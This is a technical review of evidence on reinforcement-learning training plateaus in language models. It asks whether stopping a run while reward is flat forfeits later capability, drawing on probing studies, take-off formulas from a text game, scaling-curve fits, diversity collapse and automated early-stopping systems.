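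This is good evidence about short training of a model that can already solve some of the problems. It is weaker evidence about take-off from a near-zero plateau, where getting the format right would not be enough to earn reward. Du and colleagues tracked features only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could have missed a feature that becomes active only halfway through a solution, when the model has to combine two intermediate results. They designed a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

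Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what the model already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several models with one shared dictionary of features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mainly changed the strength of features the models shared.

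The weights show no obvious sign of a sudden reorganisation either. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weights and outputs changed almost linearly during training, with a linear fit explaining more than 70 percent of the variation. But these runs used models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which could already reason before training. Even in a run with a near-zero plateau, reward could jump while the weights changed steadily, because reward on long problems can rise suddenly when accuracy on each step improves smoothly.

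### What a probe measures

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's internal state. Researchers collect states from two kinds of example, such as solutions with and without a mistake, and train the probe to tell them apart. They often report its performance as AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

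Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They planted three kinds of error in correct solutions to grade-school problems: adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation, and changing the scale of a result. They then trained probes to detect each error from the model's state at a later step that depended on it.

The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint. For the added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, and the variation was smaller than the margin of error. Results for the other two errors were similarly flat. A probe used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance on the reasoning steps. The method could therefore detect a change caused by training, which appeared in the final answer rather than the reasoning.

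The first checkpoint came from step 200, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. If this model changed on the same schedule as the one in Du and colleagues' run, most of the change was over by then. First-attempt accuracy also rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, so there was little improvement to explain. And the probes measured only how well the model represented arithmetic errors, so they could have missed a new way of combining steps.

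### The concept network is a model, not an observation

In *How LLMs Learn to Reason*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose that RLVR first creates separate "skill islands" and then connects them into a "concept web". Their proposal comes from CoNet, a toy model in which reasoning is a walk through a fixed random network from a question to an answer. Training changes only the probability of following each link.

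At step 20, CoNet had a few short, reliable paths. By step 50 it had many, but they weren't connected. By step 800 they had merged into one large web whose nodes averaged about two links each. That is close to the minimum for a connected network, since joining n nodes takes at least n − 1 links and each link has two ends. Such a web has few alternative routes, so paths between distant points tend to be long, and losing one link can cut off a whole branch.

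Hu and colleagues then compared CoNet with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained by RLVR. In both, reward rose quickly and then slowly, and correct solutions became shorter and then longer. Performance in both dropped sharply after a little supervised fine-tuning and recovered quickly when reinforcement learning resumed. In CoNet, the fine-tuning had broken a few critical links, which further training repaired.

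These similarities make the account plausible, but Hu and colleagues saw the web only in CoNet. They call extracting such a graph from a language model's internal states a formidable open problem. The similar curves could also have other causes. For example, fine-tuning might change the style of the answers and reinforcement learning might quickly restore it, without any web of concepts breaking or reconnecting.

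The account also concerns a plateau that follows a rapid gain, when the model is already earning reward. In CoNet, the islands join during this slow phase. Even if language models do form such a web, this wouldn't show that one forms while reward is near zero.

### A test on the HAS puzzles

DELTA's HAS run would suit a direct test because researchers know part of what the model had to learn, namely which earlier node to return to after a mismatch. They could find the components in the finished model that select this node, confirm by ablation that the model needs them, and then measure them at checkpoints from the 450-step plateau. Suppressing these components during training would test whether their growth causes the take-off.

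If the components had grown steadily throughout the plateau, the model would have been building the skill before reward rose. If they appeared only as reward rose, the plateau would look more like a period when the model had too few successes to learn from. With several seeds, the test could also show whether different runs build the same circuit.

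## Does stopping during a plateau forfeit the later gain?

Stopping on a near-zero plateau can forfeit a gain in three senses:

- The stopped model lacks an ability that more training would have given it.
- The ability is out of reach for good, so resuming from the last checkpoint would not produce it.
- The compute saved by stopping could not have produced the ability in another way.

A single training curve can show that a model stopped during a plateau lacks the ability that appears later in the run. If reward is near zero at step 300 and near-perfect at step 500, the step-300 checkpoint is the worse model.

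A permanent loss is harder to demonstrate. Researchers would have to stop several runs on the plateau, resume them, and compare them with runs that never stopped. They would need many seeds, because runs with identical settings can end differently. A fair test would also restore more than the model's weights. *AutoRL* (2026), a system in which AI agents manage training runs, also restores the optimizer, the trainer, the state of the rollouts, the step counter and, where available, the random-number state and the position in the training data. A run resumed with all of this continues the original run after a pause, so there is little reason to expect a permanent loss. The risk is greater if the developer saved only the weights or saved nothing.

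Whether the compute had a better use is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by comparing continued training with other uses of the same compute, such as starting again, adding easier problems or changing the reward.

No published experiment appears to have stopped training a pretrained language model during a near-zero plateau, resumed it, and compared the result with uninterrupted runs. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues came closest, but they used very small models trained from scratch.

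### What a single curve can show

DELTA's published curves show that a model stopped on the plateau would have lacked the later gain. On the HAS puzzles, performance began to rise sharply about 450 steps into the final stage of training. On the bouncing-ball problems, the rise began around step 200 of a 300-step run, so stopping at step 150 would have left a model that solved almost nothing.

These curves can't show how often waiting leads to a gain, because they come from runs that someone chose to continue. Suppose developers start 100 runs on hard tasks, abandon 80 while reward is flat, and continue the other 20, and reward later jumps in five of those. If papers report only those five, every published plateau ends in a jump, even though 15 of the 20 continued runs never jumped and nobody knows what the 80 abandoned runs would have done.

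Sun and colleagues reduce this bias by publishing a failed run, PREPEND. But that run also ended while the full-pass rate was flat, so it shows only that no take-off came before the end. An unbiased estimate would need a record of every run, including when and why each one stopped.

Such a record would also have to distinguish hard tasks from faulty setups. In *CoTrace* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer's command line, every run scored zero at first, which looked like a limit on the model's ability. The model never issued the command that submits its work, and giving it more room to respond didn't help. Reward rose above zero only after the researchers repaired the prompts and pointed the test environment at the right directory, so more training steps on the faulty setup would have been wasted.

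Average reward can also hide a plateau. Sun and colleagues warn that the hardest problems may need hundreds or thousands of training steps each, and that a model training on a large mixed collection is unlikely to practice any one of them repeatedly. At 48 problems per step, a pass through the 742 HAS problems takes about 15 steps, but a pass through 100,000 takes over 2,000. A developer who stops when the average levels off may therefore stop before the model has tried the hardest problems more than once or twice. DELTA doesn't include a training run on a mixed collection that tests this.

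### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a text game in which they could control how rare the right move was. The player is in a room, and one to three obstacles block the exit. Two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, comes with a hammer and the usual tool, a key.

In most games, the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games, the lock has changed and only the hammer opens the chest. Every failed attempt produces the same word, "nothing", so the player can't tell whether the key failed by chance or because the lock has changed.

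If 5 percent of locks have changed, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a lock has changed is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. When only one attempt is left, the hammer is the better choice if that chance exceeds about 44 percent. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The models learned the game from 9 million written examples. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters, about a four-hundredth the size of DELTA's main model. The examples mixed play from one player who switched tools at sensible times and another who kept trying the usual tool until it had failed four times. The researchers varied the mix so that a switch after two failures made up anywhere from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000.

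The researchers then trained each model with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. They tested it on nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. They calculated the model's exact probability of switching, so they could detect changes far too small to show up in a sample of games.

When the examples had often shown the switch, reinforcement learning improved the model's timing. For a lock that changed 5 percent of the time, the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure fell from 22 to 10 percent, while the probability of choosing it after two failures rose from 56 to 77 percent.

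When the switch was rarer, most runs learned to switch on either all nine rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. The successful runs seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

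Unlike in a near-zero plateau, the model earned plenty of reward throughout this game because the usual tool works most of the time. In the failed runs, its use of the rare move stayed flat.

### Counting the groups that succeed

GRPO can reinforce the switch only when at least one attempt in a group switches and wins. Before reinforcement learning began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimated the chance q that a single attempt at each problem would do so. From this they calculated the number of successful groups to expect over the whole run:

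D = sum over all problems of r × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

Here N is the number of attempts in a group and r is the number of times the problem comes up. Across 400 runs, this formula described the chance of take-off well:

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D))

With 10 expected successful groups, about one run in ten takes off. With 35, about half do, and with 80, about nine in ten do.

Counting successful attempts instead of groups predicts the wrong result. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. One success is enough to point a group's update towards the switch, so further successes in the same group add little. The number of different problems doesn't predict take-off either. With the same 400 problems, 1 of 10 runs took off when each problem came up once, and all 10 did when each came up eight times.

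The count also explains a failure that looked like a limit on what the models could learn. In 90 runs, the examples had shown the switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, and none of those runs took off. The researchers then trained 20 new runs at the one-in-232 level with four or eight times the original budget, and 15 took off, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted.

This controlled comparison with repeated runs gives better evidence than any single curve does that stopping early can leave a model without a gain it would probably have made. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to reach even odds, according to the formula, but the researchers did not test this.

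### How long would 35 successful groups take?

DELTA's runs used 48 groups of 16 attempts per step. If every attempt had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a group would contain a success with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16 percent. The run would then see about 0.077 successful groups per step, and 35 of them would take about 456 steps. The table gives the number of steps for other success rates and other odds of take-off:

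| Chance of success per attempt | 10 successful groups (odds of one in ten) | 35 (even odds) | 80 (nine in ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 46 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 130 | 456 | 1,042 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,302 | 4,558 | 10,417 |

At DELTA's training speed, 4,558 steps would take about two weeks on 16 H100 chips. All three success rates would look like zero on an ordinary reward chart, so a developer couldn't tell from the chart alone whether to expect a wait of a few hours or of weeks.

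The 456 steps are close to the length of the plateau on HAS, but this is probably a coincidence. The success rate during that plateau was below 1 percent, but its exact value is unknown. If it had averaged 0.1 percent, the run would have produced about 340 successful groups before take-off, ten times the threshold from the game.

The threshold also depends on the training setup. In the game, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised the required number of successful groups two- to threefold. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model raised it by about half, as did dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which standard GRPO does. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the threshold for new settings within the range they had tried, but not outside it.

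They also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. It won only 60 percent of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they did not train it with reinforcement learning. Whether the count predicts take-off in a model of that size is unknown.

### One long run or several short ones

If take-off depends partly on luck, a developer might do better to give up on a flat run and start again. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this at the one-in-232 level by dividing a budget of 1,600 steps in four ways:

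| Division of the budget | Seeds with at least one take-off |
|---|---|
| One run of 1,600 steps | 9 of 10 |
| Two runs of 800 steps | 7 of 10 |
| Four runs of 400 steps | 5 of 10 |
| Eight runs of 200 steps | 3 of 10 |

In this game, one long run beat several short ones. With ten seeds per row, the difference between nine and seven could easily be due to chance, but the difference between nine and three probably isn't.

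The formula for take-off also suggests that successes build on one another. A single run with 35 expected successful groups has about even odds of taking off. If two runs split that budget, each has 17.5 expected successful groups and a 21 percent chance of taking off, so the chance that at least one does is only 38 percent. If every successful group were equally likely to trigger a take-off, regardless of what came before, splitting the budget would make no difference.

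Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that restarting throws away progress towards the first successes. Timing may also explain part of the result. A run counted as a take-off only if the probability of switching had risen by more than 5 percentage points on at least five of the nine rules, so a short run that was just starting to improve when its budget ran out would have counted as a failure.

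They also took 30 runs that had not taken off and trained them for another 1,400 steps, and 21 of them took off. When they trained 10 fresh copies of the starting models for 1,400 steps, 9 took off. The gap between 70 and 90 percent could be due to chance.

This is the closest to a stop-and-resume experiment, and it is evidence against permanent loss, since most of the failed runs could still learn the switch. But they were compared with fresh models rather than uninterrupted runs, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the interruption itself.

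The resumed runs also had no visible advantage over the fresh ones, even though they had trained for longer in total. That is surprising if a run keeps making steady progress while its results are flat. It may be partly because the 30 runs were chosen for having failed, and so may have made less progress than average. The results support the researchers' advice to continue a run instead of repeatedly starting over, but they don't show that a failed run is a better starting point than the original model when there is enough budget for one long attempt.

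### Waiting can make the rare move rarer

In the failed runs at the rarest levels, training reduced the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. The key usually worked, so attempts that used it kept earning reward, and the model came to rely on it more. If the success rate halves, the remaining wait roughly doubles, so the step counts in the table above can be too low.

Repeating training problems, by contrast, raised the chance of a winning switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared runs with the same number of groups but different amounts of repetition, and tested them on 2,000 separate problems after 100 steps. The chance had grown 2.5-fold when each training problem came up eight times, but had fallen to 0.7 times its starting value without repetition. Two runs can therefore look equally flat on a chart while one moves closer to take-off and the other further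 away.

Even the decline was not always permanent. Six of the ten runs without repetition eventually took off, compared with all ten when each problem appeared 32 or 64 times.

The risk of similar harm from waiting on a near-zero plateau probably depends on whether some other behaviour earns reward. On HAS, the full-pass reward left the model no easy alternative. Mixed training sets are riskier because they can reward a shortcut, as happened when Prakash and Buvanesh added two-armed graphs to the hard ones.

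### A plateau caused by the learning rate

Some plateaus come from the training schedule. Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, so updates become very small towards the end of the run. Reward then levels off whether or not the model has more to learn.

Du and colleagues attribute the early plateau in their mathematics run to such a schedule. They restarted from the plateau checkpoint and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy began rising again and reached 40.8 percent. The model now put its answer in the required wrapper 98 percent of the time.

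The size of the improvement is uncertain. According to the paper, accuracy regardless of the wrapper rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent during the resumed run. But the starting point in the results table is labeled "base" and scores nearly the same as the untrained model. Its wrapper rate, for instance, is 11 percent, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model and 53 percent at the end of the earlier, shorter run. The increase in the wrapper rate therefore probably includes gains from before the restart.

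The choice of starting point matters less for accuracy regardless of the wrapper, because the shorter run had ended at 30.8 percent. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 120 problems. On a set that size, a ten-point gain is 12 problems, which could still be chance.

Also, no matched run continued on the old schedule. The explanation is still plausible, because a learning rate close to zero barely changes the weights, however much reward the model earns. In this case, a developer who stopped would lose the gain but could recover it from the checkpoint. This plateau followed an initial gain, so it provides little evidence about how long a near-zero plateau might last.

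### Released models that went back into training

After the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 32B Think, it resumed the model's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, making further passes over the same data. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME, more than 4 on a set of logic puzzles, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The released checkpoint clearly still had room to improve, and stopping there did not prevent the later gains.

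Results for the smaller version of the model are more mixed. AIML-TUDA, a machine-learning laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained the official 7-billion-parameter checkpoint for 1,850 more steps with the same data and recipe, more than doubling the length of the original run. According to the laboratory's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, the average score for following instructions rose from 64.9 to 71.5, and the average safety score rose by 3.8 points. The logic score did not change, and the reasoning, mathematics and coding scores each moved by less than two points. The score for open-ended chat fell from 52.1 to 41.6.

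Stopping earlier forfeited a gain in following instructions but avoided a large loss in chat, so whether it was a mistake depends on what the model is for.

Both cases compare a model before and after extra training. Neither involved a near-zero plateau or included an uninterrupted run for comparison. They show that resuming training can improve a capable model, but not that a flat curve is about to rise.

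Very long training can proceed without a plateau. In *JustRL* (2025), the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose smoothly from below zero to about 0.4 over 4,000 training steps. A developer who stopped halfway would have missed later improvement, but would not have been misled by a plateau. This evidence comes from a single run, and *JustRL* notes that limited compute prevented extensive controlled comparisons.

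In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the researchers periodically reset the optimizer and the reference policy during long runs to keep the model improving after it first seems to have converged. The reference policy is an earlier copy of the model, and the training objective penalises the model for drifting away from it. If the reference never changes, the penalty can hold back useful changes as well as harmful ones. A run that stalls for this reason could stay flat however long it continued, yet improve again after a reset.

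### The same compute spent another way

The most careful comparisons between continuing training and other options start from a model that had already reached a saturation plateau. The second version of ProRL, a prolonged-training project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that checkpoint in two ways, one with the original 16 attempts per problem and the other with 512 attempts per problem and fewer problems per step.

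| Attempts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After 98 hours, the run with 512 attempts scored better on all three measures than the original recipe did after 134 hours. Continuing with the original recipe had brought little improvement, and some of its gain on puzzles was later lost. The differences between the runs are small, about a point in most cases, but both started from the same checkpoint and used the same hardware.

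Liu and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about a single, simplified update. The update raises the probability of sampled tokens that are correct and lowers the probability of those that are incorrect. It also shifts the probabilities of unsampled tokens, which can make a correct one less likely. A token with a probability of 1 percent has an 85 percent chance of being missed in 16 draws but only a 0.6 percent chance in 512, so larger groups of samples leave fewer correct tokens exposed to this loss.

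In the key-and-hammer game, by contrast, larger groups made take-off less likely. The difficulty there was getting a rare success into enough separate groups, and larger groups left the run with fewer groups. The ProRL model, however, could already solve many of its problems. With 512 attempts per problem, 62 percent of its samples came from groups with both right and wrong answers, which made them useful for training, compared with 41 percent at 16 attempts. Larger groups also nearly doubled the speed at which the hardware produced samples.

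New problems made a bigger difference than larger groups. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same ProRL checkpoint and trained it on 400 kinds of automatically generated problem. Each kind became harder once the model solved at least 90 percent of problems at the current highest difficulty level. The average score on six benchmarks rose 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing with ProRL's original data raised it only 0.49 points in 3,600.

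The two studies probably share a control run. The first study's 56.3 hours on 64 GPUs comes to about 3,600 GPU-hours, and Zeng and colleagues thank two ProRL researchers for supplying the checkpoint from the continued run. The evidence that waiting gains little may therefore come from one run that appears in both papers. The new problems also differed from ProRL's in both variety and difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

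There is less evidence for models that have never solved the task. Prakash and Buvanesh limited each experiment to 24 hours or 1,000 updates on four H100 chips. Within limits like these, a developer who stopped the plateaued run and mixed in suitable easier graphs would have reached the gain sooner than one who kept training on the hard graphs alone.

The researchers ran two of the failed methods about five times as long, in case the take-off was just late. But those methods sample extra continuations to score each step, which makes each update about five times slower. If the run length was measured in hours, as seems likely, the two methods made about as many updates as the others. The longer runs are then much weaker evidence against a late take-off than they appear.

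DELTA's warm-up allows a similar comparison, in which the reward changes. Sun and colleagues ended the per-test stage on HAS without forfeiting the gain, because the full-pass stage built on what the model had learned. But the full-pass stage had its own plateau, which they still had to train through.

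## When does stopping at a plateau cost little?

Stopping forfeits the least later capability on a saturation plateau, where the model has already gained most of the reward it will gain. In two papers, overlapping teams argue that ordinary GRPO runs reach this point early and that a simple curve describes their progress toward it.

Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In all four runs, reward rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

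R(t) = α·r_init + β·s + γ ÷ (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

Here R is reward, and t is the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| r_init | The model's initial reward | Differs by model |
| s | Model size in billions of parameters | 3 to 8 |
| α | Weight given to the initial reward | 1.009 |
| β | Reward added per billion parameters | 2.5 |
| γ | Height of the rise during training | 0.401 |
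| δ | Steepness of the rise | 39.9 |
| t₀ | Midpoint of the rise | 0.1 |

With these values, half of the rise occurs in the first 10 percent of training and 98 percent in the first 20 percent. The formula is better evidence of when reward rises than of how much it rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it puts reward about 20 points above the initial reward before training has begun, and training then adds only 0.4.

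The paper's advice on when to stop is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, gains are negligible after about 80 percent of one epoch (a full pass through the training data). But in the body of the paper, Nimmaturi and colleagues say the plateau starts at 20 percent of training and recommend stopping at 20 or 30 percent.

They also give a second formula, a power law:

(R_max − R) ÷ (R_max − R_min) = N^(−0.3)

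N is the number of training steps, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the run. The left side is the share of the total gain still to come. By this formula, the model achieves half of the total gain after 10 steps, 75 percent after 100 and 87 percent after 1,000. Stopping a 1,000-step run at step 200 would give up a small share of the total gain, about 8 percent by this formula and 2 percent under the S-shaped curve.

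Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive a curve instead of choosing one that happens to fit. They treat average reward like a weight on a damped spring, which settles towards a resting position. The optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, acts as inertia and makes the start slow. The resulting curve is:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

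Here t is the number of training steps, R₀ is the initial reward, R∞ is the reward at the plateau, and ω sets how quickly reward approaches the plateau. Reward rises fastest at step 1/ω and has reached 96 percent of its total gain by step 5/ω. If ω is 0.02, those are steps 50 and 250.

Ghosh and colleagues fitted this curve to runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For training reward, R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) was at least 0.91 in every setting. On held-out problems, it was mostly between 0.55 and 0.69 when groups had four rollouts, and they attribute these lower values to testing only every 100 steps. They fitted each curve to the whole run, so the high R² shows that the formula can describe a finished run, but a stopping rule requires forecasting an unfinished one, which is harder.

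### Fitting a curve to a flat stretch

These models could already solve some of their training problems, so reward began to rise early. But in DELTA's bouncing-ball run, reward took off only around step 200 of 300. Stopping at 20 to 30 percent of training would have ended the run between steps 60 and 90, and stopping at 80 percent of an epoch would have ended it at step 100. Reward was still near zero at all of these points. The rule is meant for runs whose reward has already risen, so a developer can't apply it by counting steps alone.

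More basically, the spring formula is unsuitable because it assumes that the pull on reward is strongest at the start, as a spring pulls hardest when the weight is farthest from its resting position. When a model almost never succeeds, training has almost nothing to reinforce, so the pull is weakest at the start. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their equation describes the approach to the plateau, not the whole of training. They also say that the strength of the pull has to come from the slope early in training, which is about zero on a near-zero plateau.

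A fit can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 attempts every 100 steps and counts 1, 2, 2 and 2 successes. The table compares two curves that could explain these counts. The first is the spring formula with a plateau of 0.2 percent. In the second, the odds of success double every 100 steps, which gives the S-shaped growth described earlier.

| Step | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Success rate, spring formula | Success rate, doubling odds |
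|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 300 | 2 | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 800 | Not yet known | 0.20% | 6% |
| 1,200 | Not yet known | 0.20% | 51% |

The observed counts are about three times as probable under the first curve as under the second, which is only weak evidence for the first, but the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 250 by step 1,200. A developer who fits only the spring formula would miss the second forecast. If all four counts were zero, a plateau at zero would fit perfectly, whatever the value of ω. A saturating curve fitted to a flat stretch therefore predicts that the stretch will continue, whether or not a take-off is coming.

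### Solutions lost by training for longer

Continuing to train can also do harm. DELTA's REGEX run collapsed after it had converged, and failed runs in the key-and-hammer game made the rare winning move even rarer. A stable run can also lose solutions while its average score stays steady.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, but first-attempt accuracy on a validation set stayed at about 72 percent. On two harder benchmarks, average first-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between epochs 5 and 20, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

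The original model had solved about 80 percent of those problems within 256 attempts, so roughly half of the decline happened before epoch 5, while first-attempt accuracy was still improving. Stopping at the plateau would have prevented only the other half.

The researchers also followed individual problems on three held-out benchmarks. The original model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts, and the final model failed every attempt on 152 of these. The model had solved 70 of the 265 problems that the original never solved after two epochs of training, but the final model solved 38 of them, so some of the early gains were lost.

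Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can easily miss it the next time. Of the 152 lost problems, the original model had solved 61 only once. But if training had made no difference, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, and there were four times as many losses as gains. The original model had also solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. If a model's success rate stays the same and it succeeds five times across two tests of equal size, all five successes will fall in the first test only 3 percent of the time.

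Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model comes to solve fewer problems within 256 attempts because it keeps training on problems it can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further updates on that problem can hardly improve this chance, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers. To test this explanation, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, with a reward of −1 for each failure so that these problems still affected the updates. On the harder benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts then rose above the original model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower that share. They ran each method once.

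They then measured what stopping early would cost, using a version of the algorithm that gives less weight to successful attempts:

| Benchmark | First attempt, epoch 5 | First attempt, epoch 20 | Within 256 attempts, epoch 5 | Within 256 attempts, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.0% | 76.5% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.3% | 38.5% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| MinervaMath | 36.0% | 38.9% | 79.4% | 77.9% |
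| AIME 2025 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, stopping at epoch 5 gave first-attempt accuracy 2 to 3 points lower than the longer run, but success within 256 attempts was 1.5 to 3.7 points higher. The longer run was better for a model that has to answer once, while the earlier checkpoint suits a system that samples many answers and checks them. The earlier checkpoint may also suit a developer who plans more reinforcement learning on hard problems, because later training can reinforce only solutions the model still produces.

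### Problems that stay unlearned

Reward often stays low even on problems that a model occasionally solves, where waiting seems most justified because training has successes to reinforce. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that models initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. They call a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it less than 10 percent of the time when validation performance levelled off. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

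| Model | Learned | Unlearnable despite successes | No success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

To test whether too few successes explained the gap between learned and unlearnable problems, the researchers gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect answers in each update, reusing saved correct answers where necessary. The gap remained, as it did when they loosened the limits on how far an update could move the model, trained on correct solutions from another source, or used groups of 64 rollouts on the unlearnable problems alone.

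Some problems may be unlearnable because the model reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. A language model that graded the reasoning behind correct answers gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learned ones. In one example, the model being trained was asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, described the region as a square, and still arrived at the expected answer of 32. Reinforcing an answer like that teaches the model little about volumes. The updates from unlearnable problems also pointed in different directions from those of other problems, so training on those other problems was less likely to help. These findings are correlations, however, and don't establish why learning failed.

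Whether a problem counts as "unlearnable" also depends on when training stops. In longer runs, reward on some of these problems rose sharply while validation performance fell, though Chen, He and Zhao give no figures for this. The pattern suggests that the model was memorising answers. If so, stopping earlier would have forfeited a jump in reward on the training problems that was not worth having.

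A whole run can stay flat for a similar reason, when the reward favours something other than solving the task. Verma ended the software-repair run at step 146, with average reward at 0.181, slightly below its level at step 16. Only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs as before. The reward included points for activity, such as issuing commands and producing edits, so more steps could have taught the model to do more of these without repairing more bugs. Ending the run probably forfeited little capability, but nobody continued it to check, as with DELTA's PREPEND run.

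### Letting a language model decide

A developer running many experiments can't study every curve, so some systems automate the decision to stop a run. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which language models manage GRPO training. The system builds a tree of runs, most of which use new settings and start from an earlier run's checkpoint. Every 15 minutes, a language model compares plots of the current run with those of the best completed run, and ends the current run if it predicts that the run is unlikely to do better.

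Across four tasks, the system ended 62.1 percent of runs early, which Fang and colleagues estimate cut GPU use by 40 to 60 percent. Early stopping made little difference to accuracy on a music-theory task, where they repeated the search without it. The best model scored 82.2 percent with early stopping and 82.8 percent without, a difference of three questions on a 500-question test. The search without early stopping used compute only 29 percent as efficiently.

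This comparison doesn't show how many of the stopped runs would have improved later. A search needs only one good run, so it can discard several late improvers and still finish with a strong model. Fang and colleagues don't appear to have measured how often this happened, which they could do by training a random sample of the stopped runs to the end. Even if none of 20 sampled runs improved, the true share of late improvers could be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

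The system can also end a run without discarding its checkpoint. In the music-theory search, validation accuracy on one branch had been stuck at about 67 percent. A language model attributed this to overly cautious settings and proposed several changes, including a higher learning rate. Accuracy reached 83 percent in the next phase, but that phase also ran for 100 steps instead of the previous 20, so the new settings may not account for all of the improvement.

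The method is riskier on a near-zero plateau. Until it took off, such a run would look worse than any completed run that had learned something, so the language model would have good reason to end it. Nine of the 19 chemistry subtasks in the study stayed at zero under every method. Early stopping can't fully explain this, because the random and grid searches ran to completion and also scored zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the 4-billion-parameter model lacked a necessary skill, writing valid chemical notation. That may be right, but their best chemistry run lasted only 180 steps, while DELTA's HAS run spent about 450 steps on its plateau.

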